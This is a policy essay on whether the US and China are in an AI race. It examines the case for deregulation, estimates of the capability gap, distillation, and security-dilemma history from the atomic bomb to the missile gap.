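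To get from "China is a serious rival" to "we need fewer safety rules" takes several more steps, which Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". In its full form, it says that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. This requires three things to be true:

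- The lead that a country gains by deregulating must last.
- Regulation must slow innovation down considerably.
- The extra speed must make the country safer overall, even after counting the dangers that the missing rules would have prevented.

Abiri rejects all three. He argues that the first fails because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that drops a permanent safeguard may therefore gain only a few months' advantage. This is persuasive if AI keeps spreading at that speed, but less so if recursive self-improvement lets a short lead grow.

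His case against the second is weaker. Abiri says that clear rules often help innovation because companies know what to expect, and he cites car makers' response to environmental standards. As he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But car makers plan new cars years ahead, so a delay they would hardly notice could make a frontier AI company fall behind.

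The third assumption matters most, and people who invoke the race rarely defend it. Abiri argues that weaker oversight would make it easier for adversaries to spread disinformation, for small groups to develop biological weapons and for companies to release systems that nobody can control. If two countries both deregulate for fear of each other, each faces these dangers from its own companies as well as its rival's, and neither gains a lead, which is why the title says "mutually assured". His argument shows why a safety rule's drawbacks must be weighed against the danger it prevents, a comparison that the slogan about winning leaves out. It doesn't show that every such rule is worthwhile.

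### Governments that lead in neither models nor chips

Most governments have no realistic chance of coming first. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable AI models, China fifteen and Europe three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in AI clusters, China 15 percent and all other countries together about 10 percent. The governments of these other countries still hear from their own companies and from Washington that they are falling behind.

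The European Union passed the AI Act, the first broad law on AI, in 2024. Altman had said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules were too strict. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Two months later, the European Commission published a plan to make the EU a global leader in AI and improve its competitiveness. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would start by December 2027 at the latest, instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices would start in August 2028, instead of August 2027.

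The European Commission gave two reasons for delaying rules in the AI Act. It said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, and that simpler rules would help European companies innovate and compete. The first reason would justify a delay even if Europe had no rivals. It also fits the original proposal, which would have let the rules start earlier if the standards were ready sooner. The second is closer to a fear of being left behind, but a delay is a poor remedy for that. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, so American and Chinese companies would get the same extra time as European ones.

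Governments may also have been responding to pressure from an ally, the United States. Abiri describes how the Trump administration threatened to withdraw from international AI agreements and pushed its partners to deregulate too. A European minister who expects tariffs or a quarrel with Washington faces real pressure, but building AI faster wouldn't remove it.

The Dutch government worries instead about dependence on non-European AI providers. Its international AI strategy, published on July 3, 2026, describes this dependence as an economic and security vulnerability, according to DWealth News' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?*. The government wants stronger European infrastructure and closer cooperation with like-minded countries. A country with this fear needs to be able to switch if a supplier raises prices or a foreign government cuts off access, which doesn't require being first. Späth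 thinks managing dependence in this way is the most that states other than the two leaders can achieve.

Many governments are turning to "sovereign AI", which usually means building up domestic companies and infrastructure. Chatham House (2026) expects this to tie governments more closely to technology firms and warns that it could divide the world into competing blocs. American companies can also profit from sovereign AI. The AI Now Institute observes that the arms-race story can win them support from their own government and from others that want a chance to compete. A government that buys its data centre's chips and models from the United States still depends on the supplier, even though the equipment is on its own territory.

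Aspen Digital (2025) describes a meeting of people from government and defence in Britain. The resulting paper says the UK cannot outcompete China in developing technologies like AI, and warns against reducing the relationship to a "technology arms race". It recommends looking for common ground on AI safety and working out which policies would let Britain compete and cooperate with China at the same time. Participants also asked for practical, evidence-based challenges to the government's policy on China.

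## Whether China is racing, and how far behind it is

Evidence-based policy on China has to distinguish the country's goals in AI from its progress. A country could nearly match the best American models while mainly wanting more productive factories, or race for AGI and fall further behind every year.

### AGI in Beijing's plans

China's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, health care, education and government. Its target is to integrate AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030. Singer (2025) expects China to miss that target, in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor, told a panel in Davos that the policy document never mentions AGI or chips, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He thinks the government understands that both matter but puts more weight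 on adoption.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes targets in the same document as linked to AGI. Both accounts could be accurate if the targets would help with AGI but don't name it, though such targets are weak evidence that China's central government wants AGI. The foundation's evidence about local government is stronger, since Beijing's city authorities and several provinces have run AGI initiatives since 2020.

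China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, mentions AGI. The draft called on the country to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", as translated in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). A commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI" and that government plans have used it since 2017. But ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that "general-purpose AI" no longer fits, because the new plan lists general-purpose large models separately. Xinhua, a state news agency, also chose "artificial general intelligence" for its English translation.

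If that is right, the plan is the first important national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). The plan gives AGI less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. Many of its other passages on AI repeat the AI+ document almost word for word, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, and Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone "remarkably subdued". Beijing seems to want to keep the possibility of AGI open while putting most of its effort into wider use of AI.

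The government's past behaviour fits this reading. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes how Chinese companies had to hold back new models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules and granted the first approvals. ChatGPT had just shown how far behind those companies were, and a government desperate to reach AGI first would hardly have slowed them down then.

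In July 2026 Xi Jinping also supported open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai, as ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* recounts. A leader who expected the best model to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to let rivals download it. However, giving models away also helps developers who are behind win customers, and Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed. Chinese developers might stop sharing their models if China took the lead.

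### Has the state pooled its chips?

A secret AGI project wouldn't appear in a public plan, but it would need a lot of compute in one place. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the amount of compute a single project can use matters more than a country's total. By its estimate, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. The forecasters imagined China starting to concentrate its chips in one national effort in 2026.

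There is little public sign that China has pooled its chips to reach AGI. In 2025, The Wire China described nearly opposite policies, which increase the supply of compute and data to large and small companies alike. In 2026 leading Chinese developers were still looking for chips abroad. The White House said that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In November Zhipu, another leading developer, reportedly delayed new models because it had lost access to rented chips elsewhere in Asia (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*). If China had pooled its chips, it would probably not have left two of its best companies short, unless it had chosen to supply a third company instead.

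### What Chinese company leaders want

Some Chinese executives are more ambitious than their government. Kyle Chan, writing for Brookings, finds that Chinese developers talk about AGI less than American ones do and compete more on efficiency, adoption and robotics. He names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions.

Liang came to AGI late. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. At the time, the company was also considering nuclear fusion and air taxis. By July 2024, Liang was warning that China would always be a follower unless it learned to originate as well as imitate.

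Zhipu's aims are less clear. One of its co-founders told Elon Musk on X that China would match Anthropic's Mythos model before the end of 2026, but a company could promise to catch up without caring about AGI.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has accepted a disadvantage in the hope of overtaking its competitors, not just catching up. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let the company overtake anyone. He admitted that the ban was making ByteDance fall behind, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The ban may have had another motive, since The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.

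There is therefore fairly good evidence that China's government wants wide use of AI rather than to be first to AGI, but the evidence is much weaker for some Chinese companies. This is only limited reassurance, because the American race to AGI also began with companies. A country can also be dangerous without AGI. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and attack.

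### How to measure a gap in months

A capability gap is the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's on the same tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score per model. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and measures the time since the best American score was last no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap was largest in May 2024, because until then no Chinese model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4, which was 14 months old. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and was never less than four.

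The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each question by finding the values that best fit the actual results. It assumes that the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). A model therefore has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73 percent chance if its ability is one unit above the difficulty.

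In April 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to publish, V4 seemed only two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 scored 97 percent on a well-known mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100 percent. On a private programming test that developers couldn't prepare for, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results.

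Measuring the gap in months can also make a difference in ability look small. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving.

### The summer when China seemed to catch up

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that America's lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up at the frontier (Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

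In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 showed that K3's lag depended heavily on the measure. K3 was only about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, where K3 was strong. On Epoch's index, it trailed by 4.4 to 5.3 months, and on a set of very hard mathematics problems it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers also found K3 well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks.

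By mid-September newer models had pushed K3 down to ninth place, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In the same month Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months, based on how long a task they can complete (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Mozilla campaigns for open models. Its comparison is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the US, because most of the best open models are Chinese. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made the same comparison for cybersecurity.

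| Estimate | Time | Basis | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Many tests combined | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine tests | About 8 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis's index | About 1.5 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks, open against closed models | 4.4 |
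| Barry | Late 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

Most estimates put China four to eight months behind, and they show no steady decline. By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, although Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months as chips and American models become harder for Chinese companies to use.

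All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level has to be forecast, and it can be much longer. In July scaling01 projected that China would match Mythos in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. That is about twice the gap measured by looking back.

Release dates may also understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, while Chinese companies tend to release models as soon as they can. For this reason, the newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months to the seven months in its December 2026 analysis of a slowdown. The two months are the writer's own estimate, which outsiders can't check without knowing when each company finished its models.

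### What copying is worth

China is less far behind than its supply of chips would suggest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP calculates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, ChinaTalk reports.

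Distillation lets a company skip some of the most expensive work. American developers now spend over half their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and learns from those that succeed. A follower can train its own model directly on the successful answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The American developer Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

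These facts show that distillation can work and that companies try hard to do it, but they don't show exactly how many months it saves. The DeepSeek experiment used a small model and a teacher from the same company, and IFP had to rely on scarce evidence of this kind. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, similarly estimates in the Hindustan Times article that the gap could almost double without distillation.

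Followers have other ways to save effort, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. They can pick up ideas from papers and departing staff, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. Knowing that something is possible also helps, as with o1. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release.

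Part of China's success might come from using chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, because companies with more compute can test more ideas, and the Chinese methods also spread to American companies.

American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting answers to train their own models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. But Chinese resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. Hiding the reasoning also protects programming skills less well than other skills, because customers can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. The next few Chinese models should show how much their developers had depended on copying.

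### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

ChinaTalk argues that if American companies lost six months, China would slow down too, because Chinese companies copy American ones and would soon have less to copy. Many people fear instead that China would carry on at full speed and cut a seven-month gap to one month.

A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the gap is *g* months, that the United States loses *d* months of progress, and that a share *c* of Chinese progress depends on new American advances. China then loses *c* × *d* months itself, so the new gap is *g* − (1 − *c*) × *d*. With a gap of seven months and a six-month American delay:

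| Share of Chinese progress that depends on new American advances | Gap after the delay | Delay that would end the lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 7 months |
| A quarter | 2.5 months | 9.3 months |
| Half | 4 months | 14 months |

Nobody has measured *c*. IFP's finding that distillation recovers half of the compute lead doesn't mean half of each month's Chinese progress comes from copying.

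A government could instead limit how much compute companies use to develop AI. On IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage in compute gives the United States a 13-month lead, or a little over three months for each doubling. If American companies gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall to 8-fold and the lead from compute would eventually fall to just under 10 months. If distillation still recovered 6.5 months, the United States would keep a lead of about three months. If distillation instead recovered half of any lead, nearly five months would remain. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

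Delaying only the release of new models would reduce the American lead even less, because American research would continue while Chinese companies waited longer for something new to copy. Chinese models might catch up with publicly available American models while the American lead, counting unreleased models, stayed the same or grew. A government that looked only at public rankings would then think the delay had failed.

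There are good reasons to be less confident. When a slowdown begins, Chinese companies would still have months of American work to learn from, so the gap might at first shrink almost as fast as people fear. The effect ChinaTalk describes would be weaker in a short slowdown than in a long one. China could also respond by concentrating its chips in one project, or more companies could follow ByteDance and stop depending on American models.

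Preventing distillation would also change the calculation. If copying stopped completely, *c* would fall to zero and each month of delay would reduce the gap by a month. But the gap would then be closer to 13 months, so a six-month delay would still leave about seven. Recursive self-improvement would be more worrying, because each month of delay would matter more.

ChinaTalk's estimates don't depend on China slowing down voluntarily. The state newspaper *China Daily* called Amodei's September proposal to pace AI development a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's technology policy research, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem.

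Most safety rules would slow American companies far less than a six-month pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. This is a rough guess, but even if the true effect were five times as large, the rules would use up only a small part of America's lead.

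### Why no lead feels large enough

Amodei's version of pacing allows democracies to slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, so applying it requires putting a number on that lead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. They wanted stricter controls so that the United States would feel comfortable slowing down, but in practice they seemed to think a larger lead was always better.

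David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the US lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). He could have concluded the same from a lead of 18 months. It's sensible to want a margin for error when estimates vary this much, but someone who can't say how large a lead would be enough hasn't really given a condition for slowing down.

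Qian's explanation is that people look past the test results to other advantages China supposedly has. She thinks three of these would matter little during a slowdown.

Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though people point to famous researchers who returned to China. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. But the figure of 87 doesn't cover people who never left China, and according to 80,000 Hours, a growing number of top researchers now stay there to work. Qian's better argument is that where people work changes too slowly to matter much in a slowdown of a few months.

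China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that Americans have more electricity per person, but the number of people sharing a grid is irrelevant to a data centre. Her main objection, which is stronger, is that China lacks advanced chips and extra electricity can't replace them, though it does make inefficient chips cheaper to run. One of Huawei's forthcoming AI chips offers 2 petaflops, a measure of computing speed, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin at the same low numerical precision.

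China's government can also collect enormous amounts of data about its citizens, but language models learn mostly from the internet. Only about 1.1 percent of internet content is in Chinese, and large Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Developers increasingly need specialised exercises for the later stages of training, and Chinese companies still buy some of these from abroad.

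Qian's evidence that anxiety drives the demand for an ever larger lead comes mainly from conversations and the arguments people make, so she can't say how often it does. Some officials may have good reasons to distrust the tests. But her account explains why new measurements have calmed so few people since DeepSeek's R1. Someone who worries about chips, factories, electricity and talent can always find one on which China is gaining.

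### Several contests, with different leaders

*The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026) distinguishes four areas: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technology and standards other countries use, and AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A country can be ahead in one and behind in another, and China leads in some of them.

The United States is clearly ahead in models and further ahead in compute. China does better at getting people to build on its models. About 70 percent of the adapted models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese one, according to Trivium China. But that popularity has not brought in much money, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, 80,000 Hours reports.

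Kahl, a former Pentagon official, expects neither country to win outright. He thinks the most likely result is an uneven split in which American companies sell the most advanced services, while Chinese companies spread slightly weaker, cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines. In his view, Trump's decision to sell H200 chips to China makes this more likely. He wants the United States to prepare for a long competition and work with China on shared risks.

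The main challenge to this view is the possibility of recursive self-improvement. If a small lead in models let a country design better chips, robots and weapons within months, the contest over models would decide the rest. If progress stays closer to its present pace, each contest needs its own policy. A faster American language model does little for a car factory that has no robots, and a six-month pause in training would not remove robots from factories that have them.

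## How belief in a race can create one

If China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, an American government that treats it as a rival for AGI could still turn it into one. This would take four steps:

1. One government believes that a rival is ahead, or soon will be.
2. It spends more, relaxes the rules for its own companies and restricts what the rival can buy.
3. The rival can't be sure that these are only precautions, so it speeds up too.
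4. The first government takes the rival's new effort as proof that it was right.

By the fourth step the belief is true, even if it was false at the start, just as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank. But the loop can break if the rival doesn't notice, decides that it can't compete, or had planned to speed up anyway. The last case is hard to rule out, because events then follow the same order even though neither side has influenced the other.

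Several contributors to the Bennett School of Public Policy's essay collection warn about this loop. Verity Harding calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" and expects leaders who believe in a finish line to refuse ever to slow down or help anyone else, according to Computer Weekly. The economist Diane Coyle thinks the metaphor particularly harms middle-sized powers because it makes their AI policy look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. The school's follow-up essay, *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), recommends that countries secure a place in global production networks and fix weak points in their infrastructure.

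Harding prefers to compare AI to the space race, which she believes diplomacy turned into a rivalry with rules. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing, while they were still racing. The treaty supports her hope for diplomacy, but it also suggests that believing in a race needn't prevent an agreement. The essayists explain why race talk might be self-fulfilling, but they don't measure how much it changes what governments do.

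### How a precaution becomes a threat

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how the third step, the security dilemma, leads to the fourth. He points out that a householder can put bars on the windows without frightening the neighbours, but before 1914 a British navy strong enough to protect Britain's imports was also strong enough to cut off Germany's trade.

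Jervis gives the example of a 1903 British army memo that compared the results of building railways towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both Britain and Russia built one, both would spend a lot of money and be no better off. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. The memo therefore recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

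The fourth step depends on a failure of empathy. A government that knows it only wants to defend itself may assume that its rival knows this too. If the rival objects, the government concludes that the rival must be planning an attack. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO alliance should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. By this reasoning, any Soviet protest would be evidence of guilt.

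Jervis also explains that the dilemma is worse the more a state would lose by holding back while its rival didn't. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. Someone who expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage thinks a state could not recover from being cheated even once, so that expectation makes the dilemma worse even if it is mistaken.

It also matters whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence is easier, a state can restore its safety by adding less than its rival did. Suppose that one country adds 10 units of military strength and that each side answers every increase with half as much. The increases soon shrink towards zero, and the first country adds 13.3 units in total and the second 6.7. If each side answers with nine-tenths as much, the totals are 52.6 and 47.4. If each side matches or exceeds the other's increases,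 the totals grow without limit.

Finally, states are safer if they can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Jervis combines this with the balance between attack and defence.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Most dangerous, because even peaceful states behave like aggressors | States may alarm each other, but all can be fairly safe |
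| **Preparations look different** | Aggression is possible, but it gives some warning | Safest |

AI probably belongs in the top row, since the same data centre can look for software flaws to fix or to exploit. Its column is less clear. Rendall and colleagues note that several writers want to develop AI that favours defenders, but think more research is needed on whether this is possible. Leaders' beliefs also matter. Jervis places Europe before 1914 close to the most dangerous box because its leaders thought attack had the advantage, although the war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured defence.

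If both sides would hold back provided the other did, mutual inspections can help a great deal by calming immediate fears and giving warning of cheating. Inspection is harder for AI than for missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't easily be counted and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Inspectors could count chips and data centres more easily, but they still wouldn't know how well a company uses its chips.

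This seems to conflict with the 2013 race model, in which knowing more about rivals usually makes disaster more likely. The difference is that the teams in that model have no way to agree to hold back.

A government can also worry too much about the security dilemma. In the 1930s, many British leaders blamed the First World War partly on this kind of misunderstanding. They treated Hitler as the insecure ruler of a country with legitimate grievances and tried to reassure him, which, Jervis writes, "helped destroy Europe".

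### Four races in which people feared losing

Four cases from the 20th century show how such fears can turn out. They are famous, so we can't judge from them how often these fears are justified.

| Rival's project | What people expected | What was true | When they found out | What they did then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Possibly ready by 1943 | Germany had only a modest research project | Gradually, from late 1943 to spring 1945 | Finished the American bomb |
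| Soviet long-range missiles | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 | A handful | During 1961 | Built 1,000 Minuteman missiles |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | A Japanese lead in AI and computing by the early 1990s | Useful research but little commercial success | By 1992 | Had already cut some programmes |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Most likely in 1953 | First test in August 1949 | September 1949 | Sped up work on the hydrogen bomb |

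The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first, because Germany had excellent physicists and had started early. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States could. He had no intelligence about German work, but assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did. The Germans did know as much, but at about the same time they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. According to the Nuclear Museum, they never expanded their research into a large industrial programme.

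The loop stopped after the second step because the Germans knew little about the American project and didn't respond to it. By the end of 1943, British intelligence thought the German project was going nowhere, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wouldn't rely on this while any doubt remained. In November 1944 investigators found German documents in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the investigators' scientific leader, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* includes his recollection that the discovery came eight months before the first American test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory because the original reason for the work had gone. The others carried on, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which was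 not close to having one.

Belief in a missile gap began with real Soviet achievements. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes it partly to the shock of Soviet missile tests and space flights from the summer of 1957, and partly to people who publicly compared estimates of future Soviet missiles with American plans. The CIA was defending its own record, but admits that its estimates contributed. One estimate, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, put the likely number of Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers in mid-1961 at 140 to 200.

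New evidence, including satellite photographs, showed that this estimate was far too high. In September 1961 American intelligence cut it to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). Later accounts usually put the true number at four. The Soviet Union had decided to build only a few of its bulky first missiles while it developed a smaller one, but its leaders had encouraged the world to think it had many more. The US Air Force's intelligence chief still insisted on about 50. One of his reasons for believing in missiles that nobody had found was that the aggressive Soviet foreign policy suggested a large force.

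Robert McNamara, the new American defence secretary, looked through satellite photographs himself in January 1961 and said in February that there was no sign of a large Soviet effort to build missiles, according to Military Wiki. President Kennedy still asked Congress for more missiles in March. In 1967 McNamara said that the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and that an "action-reaction phenomenon" drives arms races.

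The Soviet side of that reaction is harder to establish. Much of the early growth in Soviet launchers would probably have happened without Kennedy's build-up. A later State Department estimate put 105 to 120 of them in operation by October 1963. American intelligence had found 18 Soviet missile bases by then, and the Soviet Union had begun building all of them before December 1961. It had started at least one in 1959, and had urgently wanted the new missile since about 1958. Kennedy's decisions may have influenced the growth later in the decade.

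In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year civilian programme to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Many people in the West feared that Japan would do to the computer industry what it had done to cars and electronics. In 1983 the American defence research agency DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Several American companies formed a research consortium called MCC, and Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research. Britain started the £350 million Alvey Programme in 1983, and the European Community launched ESPRIT the next year.

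The Japanese spent roughly $400 million and produced some good research, but the specialised machines lost out to cheaper general-purpose computers. In 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone who wanted it. By then Alvey had ended and DARPA had cut much of its AI spending, mainly because its own projects had disappointed it. ESPRIT continued until 1998. Fear of Japan helped supporters win money for these programmes, but DARPA also had military reasons to want intelligent machines. Some of the work on parallel computing and speech recognition was useful. Japan didn't respond with a larger project. Its researchers published their results and welcomed foreign visitors, which made it easier to see that they weren't about to take over the industry.

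The Americans made the opposite mistake with the Soviet atomic bomb, underestimating a real competitor. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a first Soviet test was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, and an American aircraft detected the fallout a few days later. Soviet scientists had succeeded so quickly partly because spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given them the design of the American bomb.

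The Soviet effort was also partly a response to the American one. In 1942 the young physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority two weeks after Hiroshima. The United States had begun its project because it feared that Germany was racing to build a bomb. Germany wasn't, but the American project helped start a real race with the Soviet Union.

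President Truman decided in January 1950 to continue developing the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union built the bomb first, while supporters thought that would be a catastrophe. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, so American restraint alone might not have stopped them.

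### What China does in response to America

It is also hard to separate reactions from existing plans in AI. China's 2017 plan, which alarmed many people in Washington, was itself partly a reaction. The plan said that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for improving their competitiveness and protecting their security. Professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that they saw the victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the best human Go players as a kind of Sputnik moment. However, they were impressed by a working system, and their belief in a race didn't depend on American politicians declaring one.

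The clearest Chinese reaction concerns chips. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that some countries were using national security as an excuse to deny others advanced technology. According to The Insider, a Russian outlet summarising a *Washington Post* report, he said that China had answered the Biden and Trump administrations' chip controls by developing its own processors. But China had already set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal in 2015, so the 2022 controls made an existing policy more urgent.

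American words alone may also have affected Chinese policy. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that China would get only America's fourth-best chips and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported the next month that some Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting, and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20. But the regulators also cited worries about hidden security flaws in the chip, and may already have wanted companies to buy Chinese ones.

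The evidence that China reacted to Trump's AI Action Plan that same July is weaker. Three days after the White House published it, Premier Li Qiang used a conference in Shanghai to propose a global AI cooperation organisation, and China released its own action plan for global AI governance. The contrast with Trump's talk of dominance helped China present itself as the more cooperative power. But the conference takes place every year, and officials could hardly have written China's plan in three days. China's AI+ Initiative followed in August, but Li had already announced the idea in March 2024. Here the two countries were mostly following their own plans at the same time.

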